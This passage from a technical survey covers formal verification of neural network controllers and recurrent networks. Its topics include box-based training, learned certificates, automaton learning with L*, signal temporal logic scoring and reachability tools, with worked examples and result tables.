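The effect of network size is clearest for the mountain car, where going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer added about two seconds to Trainify's time and multiplied Verisig's by about 80. The pole on a cart took longest even though its network is among the smaller ones, so the number of reachable boxes evidently matters far more than network size.

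Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property, and Verisig proved eight. Of the eight that Verisig did not prove, six were of a kind it does not support. The other two were the B2 cases, where simulation found 27 and 23 runs that violated the property, so Verisig could not have proved it. Trainify's success on those two is therefore due to its training. Verisig was faster on B1. Jin and colleagues don't report how many rounds each task needed, which makes the total running time hard to judge. Training alone took around five minutes per round for the smaller mountain car network.

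The effect on reward was small. Over 100 test episodes per system, the Trainify networks did better than the ordinary ones in four of ten cases, equally well in four and worse in two. Both of the worse results were on B2, where the average reward fell from −26 to −29 and from −24 to −27. This seems acceptable, since the ordinary B2 networks sometimes miss the target. The Trainify networks also lost less reward when the researchers added moderate noise to the state, because a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same box as the true one.

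### What training on boxes costs

Like Yang and colleagues' method, this one can't verify a network already trained in the ordinary way. Such a network may pick different actions for states in the same box, so the tool would have no single action to apply to that box. One could round each state to the centre of its box before the network receives it, much as Bak and Tran did with ACAS Xu. But a proof would then cover only the rounded system, so the policy would always have to be used with the rounding.

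The other problem is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 boxes for two variables, 100 million for four and 100 trillion for seven. A policy may reach only a small fraction of them, and adaptive splitting helps, but the growth is still exponential. Jin and colleagues say that plain intervals are enough for systems with few dimensions and leave better shapes for systems with more dimensions to future work.

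The method also requires exact equations of motion, with one possible outcome for each action. It seems a very practical choice for someone who has such equations, only a few variables, and the freedom to train a new network. It makes network size almost irrelevant, which none of the PPA methods do.

### Learning a function that proves progress

A certificate for liveness plays the role that x played on the number line. Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions, which, like stored energy, fall at every step until the system settles at a rest point. But the obvious candidate often fails. For example, the mountain car's distance from the hilltop grows while the car rolls back to the left.

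Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to be the certificate. Their systems have real-valued states and random disturbances, and the aim is to prove that a run reaches a goal without first becoming unsafe, with probability at least ρ. The certificate V gives each state a positive value and must meet three conditions:

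- V is at most 1 in every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value after one step is lower by at least a fixed amount.

The slippery number line has such a certificate for ρ = 0.8, which makes the threshold 5. The certificate assigns 0.05 to state 0, 0.2 to state 1, 0.4 to state 2, 1 to state 3, and 5 to states 4, 5 and 6. From state 3, the expected next value is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.86, which is below 1. From state 2 it is 0.28, and from state 1 it is 0.085. In each case the value falls by at least 0.1 on average. A run that starts with a value of 1 or less therefore has at most a one in five chance of reaching 5. It also can't stay in states 1 to 3 forever, because its expected value would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible when every assigned value is positive. So it reaches state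 0 safely with probability at least 0.8.

To find V, a learner proposes a network and a verifier checks it, returning the states where a condition fails. The verifier divides the state space into cells. It computes the expected fall in V at the centre of each cell and requires it to be large enough to guarantee a fall across the whole cell, given a bound on how steeply the functions can change. High probabilities make this very difficult. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the start states and the unsafe ones, and such a steep function needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. They also compute tighter bounds on steepness.

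With these changes they consistently proved success probabilities as high as 99.9999%. These limits on risk are far tighter than those from probabilistic PPA, although the problems are too different for a direct comparison. The learner may also adjust the policy while it searches, so the proof applies to the adjusted policy. The check still relies on cells, so it too needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

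*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) relaxes the requirement that the certificate fall at every step. The certificate may rise for a while, as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its current value. With M = 2 and weights of 0.77 and 0.23, the sequence 10, 11, 5 meets this condition at its first value, because 0.77 × 11 + 0.23 × 5 is 9.62, which is less than 10.

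Long and colleagues start with the value function that many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn along with the policy. It estimates the total future cost from each state, but this estimate doesn't always fall as the system approaches its goal, because the algorithms usually discount future costs, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. They add a second network that learns a correction.

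A system with one variable illustrates the benefit of the new test. From state x, the next state is 2x + u, where the policy chooses u. The best policy for a given discount factor stabilises the system whenever that factor is above 1/3. An older one-step test can confirm this only above 0.81. The new test with two steps confirms it above 0.62, and more steps bring the limit closer to 1/3.

This example is weaker evidence for the relaxed condition than it appears. At a discount factor of 0.5, the policy multiplies x by about 0.72 at each step, so x² always decreases and is an ordinary Lyapunov function. It fails the one-step test because the test's conditions are stricter than necessary. The relaxed condition should be more useful for learned policies, where nobody knows a suitable function in advance. Long and colleagues report certificates for policies trained on standard control benchmarks,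 and larger verified regions when they train the policy and certificate together. However, checking M steps means evaluating the policy M times, which brings back some of the computation that bounded model checking requires.

These certificates prove that a run reaches a goal or settles down. A property such as "always eventually at the charging station" requires endless returns, so a single quantity that falls until the first visit is not enough. *Verifying Omega-regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Wang, Bai and colleagues) uses closure certificates, which are functions of two states instead of one, to prove such properties for neural controllers. The method can also prove that a property holds with probability 1 when there is random noise. The search for a certificate can still fail if the chosen form of function, such as a low-degree polynomial,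 is too simple. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses several functions together, which can succeed where no single function of the same form does.

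## Recurrent networks treated as black boxes

The policies discussed so far pick an action from the current state alone, so the same input always produces the same action. A recurrent neural network (RNN) also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with each input, so its output depends on the whole sequence of inputs so far. To verify an RNN, we have to track how its hidden state changes over time as well as how the environment changes.

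### A network with a memory

In the simplest kind of RNN, the hidden state after t inputs is

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b),

where x_t is the latest input, h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, σ is an activation function, and training sets the weights W_x and W_h and the constants b. Another layer computes the output from h_t. Two popular variants, the LSTM and the GRU, have more elaborate updates that help them keep information for longer.

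Suppose a network with a single neuron reads a log of login attempts, with f for a failure and s for a success, and should approve the log only if it never contains two failures in a row. The hidden state is one number h, which starts at 0. The input x is +1 for a failure and −1 for a success, and each input updates the state to h = ReLU(h + x). The network approves the log if h is at most 1 at the end. It correctly approves f, which gives h = 1, and rejects ff, which gives h = 2, but it wrongly approves ffs because the success brings h back to 1.

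An RNN is a transition system whose states are the hidden states and whose steps are labelled with inputs. Even this tiny network has infinitely many states, because h can grow without limit. A verifier can turn an RNN into an ordinary feed-forward network by copying it once for each step, but as in bounded model checking, the result covers only sequences up to a fixed length. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property. Particular networks, such as the login network, can still be easy to analyse.

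### Learning an automaton from the network's answers

A recurrent network can be checked without examining its hidden state, by looking only at which sequences it accepts. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn a deterministic finite automaton that imitates the network, and check the automaton instead. Such an automaton has finitely many states, and each letter leads from a state to exactly one next state. It accepts a sequence if reading it ends in an accepting state.

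The specification is also an automaton, A, which accepts every sequence the network R is allowed to approve. The network meets the specification if L(R) ⊆ L(A), where L(R) is the set of sequences the network approves and L(A) is the set A accepts. For a network that recognises valid XML documents, the specification could require every opening tag to have a matching closing tag later in the document. A finite automaton can express this requirement for a fixed list of tags, although it cannot describe XML completely.

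The learning algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a sequence, and running the network on that sequence gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether the current automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a sequence that the automaton and the network classify differently. L* treats two sequences as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that the network accepts after one but not the other.

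On the login network, L* starts by testing the empty sequence, f and s. The network approves all three, so the first automaton has a single state and accepts everything. Suppose L* then receives ff as a counterexample, because the network rejects it. The network approves both the empty sequence and f, but adding f to each gives f, which it approves, and ff, which it rejects, so the two original sequences must lead to different states. L* adds "followed by f" as a test and fills in this table by running the network.

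| Sequence | Approved? | Approved when followed by f? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes |
| f | yes | no |
| ff | no | no |
| s | yes | yes |
| fs | yes | yes |
| ffs | yes | no |
| fff | no | no |

The table has three patterns of answers, so the second automaton has three states, reached by the empty sequence, f and ff. The other rows give the transitions between them. For example, ffs has the same pattern as f, so a success leads from the third state back to the second.

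This automaton still wrongly accepts fffs, which the network rejects because h is 2. After n failures in a row, the network needs n − 1 successes before it approves the log again, and no finite automaton can count without limit. If a finite automaton matches the target and every query gets a correct answer, L* finds the smallest such automaton in a polynomial number of steps. With this network and correct answers, L* would keep adding states forever.

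### Checking while learning

Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a black box. Property-directed verification replaces it with two checks.

1. A model checker compares the automaton with the specification. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, the tool runs the network on that sequence. If the network approves it, the tool has found a real mistake and stops. If the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious, and L* uses it to correct the automaton.
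2. If the automaton accepts no forbidden sequence, the tool generates random sequences and looks for one that the network approves and the automaton rejects. L* uses any such sequence as a correction. If the tool finds none, it reports that the property holds.

For the login network, the first automaton accepts everything, including ff. The network rejects ff, so L* builds the second automaton, which accepts the forbidden sequence ffs. The network also accepts ffs, which confirms the network's mistake even though the automaton is wrong about fffs.

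The automaton also has a loop in which the letters fs lead from the state reached by f back to that state. This suggests that ffsfs and ffsfsfs are mistakes too, and they are. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this pattern a faulty flow. Their tool looks for one by repeating a loop in a counterexample up to 100 times and running the network on each version.

Now suppose the rule forbids only logs that end in two failures. The first round is the same, but the second automaton satisfies this rule, so the tool goes on to test random sequences. It finds no sequence that the network approves and the automaton rejects. None exists, because the automaton in effect stops counting at 2, so its count never exceeds h. The tool correctly reports that the property holds.

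This loop resembles CEGAR, except that the learned automaton may not be an over-approximation, because it can leave out sequences that the network accepts. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that grouping hidden states by predicates could provide an over-approximation and allow ordinary CEGAR, but this would require analysing the network's internals.

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine use L* to directly learn the set of sequences that the network accepts but the property forbids. If the learned set is empty, they report that the property probably holds, up to a small error. The method needs only a yes-or-no test of whether each sequence satisfies the property, so it can check properties that no finite automaton can express, such as "as many closing tags as opening tags".

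### What the random test guarantees

Suppose a tool draws 459 random sequences and finds no violation. If at least 1% of sequences drawn this way were violations, the probability of finding none would be at most 0.99^459, just under 1%. We can therefore be 99% confident that the violation rate is below 1%.

In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) give a general formula for pure sampling, which requires ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) samples to show with confidence 1 − γ that the violation rate is below ε. Their experiments set both γ and ε to 0.0005, which gives about 16.6 million samples. For the automaton methods, they use a tighter formula that requires about 16,600 samples for the first automaton and somewhat more for each later one, because every new test is another chance to pass by luck.

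The guarantee depends on how the tool draws the sequences. By default, it picks each letter at random and stops with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 0.1, the average length is 9, and fewer than 3 in 100,000 sequences have 100 letters or more. A network that makes a mistake on every sequence that long would almost always pass a test with 459 samples, but someone trying to fool the network could choose such a sequence.

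The sampling method also affects how many mistakes the tool finds. In 2022, Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three versions of property-directed verification on 138 test cases. Sampling random letters found mistakes in 94 cases, sampling sequences from the current automaton in 109, and a search guided by the network's output in only 30. Sampling from the automaton seems best for finding mistakes, but the violation rate is then hard to interpret because it is measured over a distribution that changes whenever the automaton does.

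So the method can wrongly report that a property holds, but every mistake it reports is real. The automaton gives no stronger guarantee than pure sampling with the same ε and γ, so any advantage it has must be in finding mistakes.

### Comparison with sampling and with extraction first

For the 138 cases, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters, and trained an LSTM to imitate each one with more than 95% accuracy on the training data. Each specification accepted everything the original automaton accepted, plus some other sequences, so any violation was a mistake in the training. They compared property-directed verification with pure sampling and with extraction first, which learns an automaton as accurately as it can before checking it. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

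| Method | Cases with a mistake found | Average length of counterexample | Average time in seconds | Average number of network queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 122 | 111 | 92 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first | 30 | 7 | 444 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 11 | 21 | 28,318 |

Extracting an automaton before checking it did badly because the automaton has to match the network on every input, including those where the specification allows either answer. The final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method. This is strong evidence for checking the specification while learning the automaton.

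The comparison with pure sampling is less clear. Sampling found mistakes in 13 more cases, and its longer average time may be due mostly to the stopping rule. In the 16 cases where it found nothing, it would have needed 16.6 million samples to finish, so nearly all of these runs probably reached the ten-minute limit. That would account for about 70 seconds of its 92-second average, and the other cases would have averaged about 25 seconds. The tool's shorter counterexamples are a more convincing advantage, since a sequence of 11 letters is much easier to study than one of 111. The tool also found a faulty flow for 81 of its 109 counterexamples.

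A second experiment used data on who met whom, and when, in seven settings, including a hospital, a school and a conference. A contact sequence is a list of people along which a disease could spread, so each meeting must come after the one before it. If C meets D, then D meets A, and then A meets B, the sequence C, D, A, B is valid. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained one network per setting to recognise valid sequences, using examples with 5 to 15 people. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on the test data. The specification required only that each neighbouring pair in a sequence had met, regardless of when.

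All seven networks violated it. In each case, the property-directed method found a counterexample with two people, taking 0.41 seconds on average and using automata with two states. Pure sampling took 0.48 seconds, and the method that extracts an automaton first took about 656 seconds. Khmelnitsky and colleagues emphasise that sampling's counterexamples had an average length of 13.1, but a single sequence of 71 people accounts for this high average, and the median was 3.

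The error is easy to see in a counterexample with two people, because the network has accepted a meeting that never took place. But the training examples had at least five people, so these mistakes are outside the range the networks learned from. They are little evidence of how often the networks fail on sequences of the intended length. Only two of the counterexamples from sampling, with 5 and 7 people, were within the training range.

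The 2022 paper also tests whether small changes to a sequence can change the network's answer. The networks had learned simple languages with 100% accuracy and were robust according to all the methods. On two examples, a communication protocol and an online shop, the property-directed method usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of sequence length, while sampling time grew in proportion to length. This supports using the method on long sequences, although there were no mistakes for it to find.

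### Temporal properties tested by sampling

Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, also treat an RNN as a labelled transition system. They write properties in linear temporal logic, which includes the operators "always" and "eventually", and use random sampling to estimate how often a network satisfies them. Some properties concern single states, and others how states follow one another. Their two test networks predict the next character in a text.

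Neither network satisfied the properties often enough for Vengertsev and Sherman to consider it safe, and both did worse on the temporal properties than on the state properties. Sampling estimated the state properties well from a small fraction of the possible computations, but needed up to 20% of them for the temporal properties.

The 20% is probably high because these two models had so few computations. The accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on how many sequences it contains, and hardly at all on their share of the total. Larger networks would therefore probably need a smaller share, which matters because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The more lasting difficulty is that a temporal violation may need a rare combination of inputs over several steps, which a random sample could miss.

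Automata-based methods are also limited because L* needs a finite alphabet, which sensor readings don't provide. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks with very large or even infinite alphabets, using a fixed set of recorded sequences instead of queries. State-space models, a newer family of networks that also carry a hidden state from step to step, should be easier to accommodate, since the property-directed loop needs only yes-or-no answers. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) compares these models with L* for learning regular languages, which are those that finite automata can recognise, but it doesn't verify a trained model.

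### Which hidden states can occur?

A recurrent policy is harder to check because its actions affect what it observes next. Many input sequences can therefore never occur, and a mistake on one of them is harmless. Marzari and colleagues call a hidden state feasible if some real history can produce it. They ask whether, given the current observation o, there is a feasible hidden state h that makes the policy choose an unsafe action.

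Suppose a robot's memory consists of two neurons, with values (1, 0) if it entered a corridor from the left and (0, 1) if it entered from the right. There is an obstacle ahead, and the policy drives forward only if the two values add up to more than 1.5. The sum is always 1, so the robot never hits the obstacle. But interval bounds only restrict each neuron to values between 0 and 1, which allows (1, 1), so a verifier using them reports a collision. This false alarm is called a spurious counterexample, and it arises here because the verifier includes a hidden state that cannot occur.

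The predicate "the two values add up to 1" would remove the alarm. It is easy to find here because we know what each neuron represents. In a trained network, the hidden values usually have no known meaning, so choosing predicates for them is much harder than choosing thresholds for speed or position.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method that tries to learn which hidden states are feasible. During training, RNN-ProVe records the hidden states that occur in each state of the environment. It uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state is feasible in a given environment state. It then samples hidden states uniformly, keeps those the classifier accepts, and measures how many of them lead to an unwanted action.

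The tested policies steer an agent around obstacles on a grid and see only the neighbouring cells. The table gives the percentage of hidden states that led to a violation, estimated from a million samples, with margins in percentage points at 99% confidence. The reference method computes the percentage without sampling, using an exact feasibility test on the smallest grid and the learned classifier on the others.

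| Grid | Hidden units | All sampled states | States the classifier accepts | Reference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87 | 1.42 ± 1.0 | 1.44 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24 | 13.37 ± 1.05 | 13.01 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94 | 0.79 ± 2.61 | timed out |

On the smallest grid, ignoring feasibility makes the policy look more than 16 times worse than it is. The close agreement with the exact test suggests that the classifier works well there. RNN-ProVe took a fraction of a second in each case, while the reference method took nearly four minutes on the smallest grid and over 17 minutes on the next.

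The results for the largest grid are weaker because the margin is more than three times the estimate, so the violation rate could be zero or above 3%. The rates could also be zero in two tasks where a pair of agents pushes a box, since the estimates of 1.18% and 1.73% are smaller than their margins of 1.76 and 2.12 points.

The stated margins may also be too optimistic. They rely on the classifier's error rate on held-out data from training, but RNN-ProVe applies the classifier to uniformly sampled hidden states, where it could be wrong more often. The percentages give rare hidden states as much weight as common ones, so they are not probabilities of a crash.

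An exact description of the feasible states would avoid these problems. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact reachable sets for ReLU RNNs in a loop with the systems they control, without copying the network for each step. It represents the sets as hybrid zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with on-off variables and can describe sets made of separate pieces. Such a set could contain (1, 0) and (0, 1) without (1, 1), so the robot's false alarm would disappear. The method is probably harder to apply to larger networks, because they need more on-off variables to describe their ReLUs.

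## Timed requirements for neural controllers of physical systems

Requirements on physical systems usually involve measurements and deadlines. For example, a car must stay a certain distance behind the car in front, and a drone must reach its target height within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such requirements by adding time limits to "always" and "eventually" and applying them to real-valued signals such as distance or speed. It also gives each run a score that shows whether the run meets the requirement and by how much.

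### Scoring a run

The simplest STL conditions compare a quantity with a threshold, as in "the distance is at least 2". The score at a given step is the margin, here the distance minus 2. Longer formulas get their scores from these margins:

- "A and B" has the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" has the higher.
- "Always A" during a time window has the lowest score that A reaches in the window.
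- "Eventually A" during a time window has the highest.

A positive score means that the run meets the requirement, and a negative score means that it doesn't.

Suppose the requirement is "for five steps the distance stays at least 2", and the distances in a run are 4, 3, 2.5, 3 and 5. The margins are 2, 1, 0.5, 1 and 3, so the score is the smallest of these, 0.5. The run would still meet the requirement if every distance were wrong by less than 0.5. The same run scores −1 on the requirement "the distance reaches 6 within five steps", because its largest margin is 5 − 6.

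Time windows can be nested. For example, it can take up to 8 + 24 = 32 steps to determine whether a system meets the requirement "visit region A between steps 5 and 8, then visit region B between 20 and 24 steps later." This number is the formula's horizon, and the methods in this section work only if it is finite.

### Turning the formula into a network

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that these scores need only minimums and maximums, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. The minimum of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b), and the maximum is b + ReLU(a − b). With a = 2 and b = 1, the minimum is 2 − 1 = 1, and with the values swapped it is 1 − 0 = 1.

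The network finds the minimum of many values by comparing them in pairs. For the margins 2, 1, 0.5, 1 and 3, the first round leaves 1, 0.5 and 3, the second leaves 0.5 and 3, and the third leaves 0.5. A window of 100 steps needs only seven rounds. This network needs no training because the formula determines all its weights.

To produce the run, Hashemi and colleagues copy the controller and a model of the physical system once for each time step. The model must be a ReLU network or linear. Each copy computes the next state from the previous one, and extra neurons carry all the earlier states forward unchanged because the formula is evaluated over the whole run. The formula's network comes last, so the complete network takes a starting state as input and outputs the score of the run that begins there.

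The temporal question is now a single-decision check of whether any input in the starting region can make one very large network produce a non-positive score. Any sound network verifier can attempt this check.

### Exact and approximate checks

Hashemi and colleagues use star sets, which describe a region by linear constraints. A tool can propagate these sets through a network layer by layer. In the exact version, whenever a ReLU could be either on or off, the tool splits the set in two and follows both parts, so the number of sets can grow exponentially. The approximate version keeps a single set that encloses both cases, which takes less time but gives looser bounds.

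| Requirement | Steps | Exact score range | Time in seconds | Approximate score range | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system reaches a region and avoids two others | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 |
| Three-variable system reaches a region and avoids two others | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 |
| Car recovers its distance within 3 steps whenever it gets too close | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 |
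| The same, with a linear model of the cars | 53 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 139 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 5.5 |

The exact version proved all four. The approximate version could not prove the first two because its ranges include negative scores, although no real run has one. On the linear car model it lost almost no precision and was 25 times faster, so it makes sense to try it first.

The checking time also depends on the formula. In another test, a moving object had to visit several regions in order, each within its own time window. The exact check took 78 seconds for two regions, 1,955 for three and 2,369 for four, although the horizon grew only from 32 steps to 35. This is probably because each additional minimum or maximum adds another ReLU that can split the sets. When Hashemi and colleagues moved the window for the last visit one step later, the lowest score fell from 0.10 to −0.33, so some starting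 states now violated the requirement.

These proofs apply to the model of the physical system. For the nonlinear systems, Hashemi and colleagues trained that model, a ReLU network, on more than a million steps generated from the known equations. The proof does not bound the difference between the network and the equations. When the score is 0.0058, an error of less than a hundredth in one variable at the wrong moment could reverse the result. The cruise-control result is much more convincing because its lowest score is 15.9.

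### Controllers that don't use ReLU

Star sets are exact only for piecewise linear networks. For other activation functions, such as the smooth function tanh, Hashemi and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how fast the score can change as the starting state changes. With this limit, called a Lipschitz constant, a finite number of test runs can cover a whole region.

The tool divides the starting region into boxes and runs the system from every corner of each box. Suppose the lowest corner score is 0.6, the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the box's diagonal is 0.25. No state in the box can then score below 0.6 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the whole box is safe. If the diagonal were 0.5, the bound would be −0.4, which is too low to prove the box safe, so the tool would split it. A corner with a negative score is a real counterexample.

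Hashemi and colleagues describe this method as sound and complete, though the splitting could go on forever if the lowest score in the region is exactly 0. In practice, it is difficult to find a good Lipschitz constant. They compute it by convex optimisation over the whole network. If it is ten times too high, the boxes have to be ten times narrower. When they used nonlinear equations of motion instead of a network model, the constants were too high to give any conclusive result.

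The smallest test, a two-variable system over 19 steps, took 90 seconds and three rounds of splitting. In another test, a quadrotor drone had to reach one of two regions and avoid a third within 20 steps of 0.05 seconds. The researchers divided its starting positions into 64 boxes, and checking each box took about 125 minutes on average. Checking all the boxes one after another would take more than five days to cover one second of flight, but they can be checked in parallel.

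### No predicates, but a fixed horizon

Neither method requires anyone to find predicates, because the thresholds in the formula are enough. The methods therefore have no refinement loop that might choose useless predicates. The exact method also produces no spurious counterexamples for the model it checks.

However, the network grows with every step, as in bounded model checking. In the longest test with a linear physical system, the controller has 90 hidden neurons and runs for 60 steps, so the complete network contains 5,400 controller neurons in 180 layers, followed by the formula. Hashemi and colleagues had to divide the starting region into 25 parts, which took about 4.3 hours in total. PPA needs only one copy of the network in each test, and its safety proofs cover runs of any length.

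A fixed horizon is enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as a landing. For a system that keeps running, a proof about the first 5 seconds doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The proof can be extended if every run is back inside the starting region at the end of the horizon, because the same proof then applies again, but someone has to choose a region with this property. Certificates are another way to remove the time limit. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes ongoing research on learned certificates for general temporal requirements.

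### Why reachable sets grow too large

Most tools for neural controllers analyze the system one step at a time instead of building one large network. They compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, use it as the starting set for the next step, and continue to the time horizon. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett et al., 2021) does this by replacing the controller with simpler linear bounds at each step.

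The linear bounds help because they preserve the relation between the state and the controller's output. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller outputs u = −x/2, so x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, a tool that only records that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 must allow x to reach 1.5 after one step. After ten steps, its bound is about 58, while the real value is at most 0.001. A tool that keeps u as a function of x computes the correct bound.

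For a real network, the upper and lower linear bounds don't coincide, and the tool has to allow any response between them. The shape of the set can add more error. Suppose a system with two variables rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and the tool encloses each result in an upright box. The box gets about 1.4 times wider per step, so after eight steps it is 16 times its original width, even though the real states are back where they started.

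In both examples, the error accumulates because each new set has to include the successors of states that no run can reach. Marzari and colleagues say that the bounds of Everett and colleagues become more conservative as the horizon grows, and that having to split the starting region limits how far the method scales. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), an earlier paper on this approach, tested it on a quadrotor with sensor noise and listed the accumulation as an open question. Everett and colleagues later suggested computing the set several steps ahead in one calculation.

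The large network of Hashemi and colleagues does this for the whole run, but in their 100-step test, the approximate score range was still about 50 times wider than the exact one.

### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools in the yearly competition on neural controllers, all of which propagate reachable sets. The table gives times in seconds for three of them. The number of steps is the number of times the controller acts.

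| Problem | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Quadrotor reaches a height and stays there | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Robot reaches a goal and avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| The same, robust training | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
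| Cart balances a pole | 500 | smaller region only | no proof | no proof |

The car problem has the same starting region as Hashemi and colleagues' cruise-control test, which took 24 to 260 seconds with the nonlinear car model. The requirements and computers differ, but a few seconds is clearly an improvement. The competition tools work from the equations of motion rather than a trained model.

The pole-balancing problem shows why the number of steps matters more than the time in seconds. Its horizon is only 10 seconds, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps. CORA found a proof only after its developers reduced the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original region.

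Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the requirement, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, but this is probably only part of the explanation. In the attempt with CORA, the reachable set itself grew out of control while simulated runs stayed stable, and JuliaReach proved the requirement when its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

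The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously rather than at fixed intervals, which can change the result. For example, a pendulum controller misses its deadline under that assumption, but the other three tools proved that it meets it when it acts every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies.

The tools also have difficulty with free choices in the environment. In one problem, a collision avoidance system advises a pilot, who can respond with any of several accelerations. The requirement applies to all of them, but the tools check only one rule for choosing at a time, such as always taking the middle acceleration or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, the first rule is safe but the second is not. PPA would treat the accelerations as possible outcomes of one action and cover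 every combination, although it would need a suitable model and predicates.

The tools could settle essentially the same problems as in 2025, and the main change was that JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons. The requirements are also simpler than STL allows, since each only requires the system to avoid a region, stay in one or reach one. None has nested time windows like the sequence of visits, so the competition provides little evidence about how well the tools handle complex timing.

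### Training a controller that is easier to check

The robust controller in the table was much easier to verify because it was trained on sets of states instead of single states. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification* (Dathathri, 2020) goes further by including the temporal requirement in the training.

For a set of starting states, the method computes an interval for every neuron, every later state and every condition in the formula. It then applies the STL rules to the lower ends of these intervals, which gives a lower bound on the score. If the bound is positive, every run from the set meets the requirement. Training combines the ordinary objective with a second one that raises this bound. The second objective has no effect once the bound reaches a chosen positive value, so training doesn't sacrifice performance for a larger margin than needed. Training begins with a small set of inputs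 and gradually extends it to the full set.

The bound is particularly loose for "eventually". Suppose a robot must recharge by step 4, and it is at the charger only at step 3 from half of its starting states and only at step 4 from the other half. Every run succeeds, but at each step some runs are away from the charger. The lowest margin is therefore negative at every step, which makes the bound negative too. Splitting the starting set can solve this, as can training the robot to arrive at the same step from every state in the set.

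Dathathri tested the method on a simulated cleaning robot in a square room divided into 25 cells. At each of ten steps, the robot had to be within a fixed number of steps of its next recharge. The table gives the percentage of cells for which the tool proved this, for starting positions within various distances of the cell's centre. Reward shaping adds rewards that encourage the required behaviour.

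| Training | Within 1.0 | Within 0.01 | Within 0.0001 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bound | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.71 |
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 77.6 | 99.2 | 12.85 |
| Reward shaping | 39.1 | 83.2 | 100 | 12.76 |

None of the robots violated the requirement in a million random simulations, so the training mainly changed what the tool could prove and may not have made the robots any safer. Reward fell very little. Even the widest starting regions cover only 16% of the room, and the proof assumes that the robot's movements are exactly predictable.

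Dathathri also applied the method to recurrent networks that produce text. One network read images of one to three digits and had to stop after the right number of digits, even if someone altered the image slightly. The tool proved this for 98% to 99% of test images, while the network's accuracy fell from 95.9% to between 94.1% and 94.9%. The largest permitted alteration can turn the whole image grey. Like the policies that are safe because they get stuck, the network then satisfies the formula without doing the task, by reporting at most one digit.

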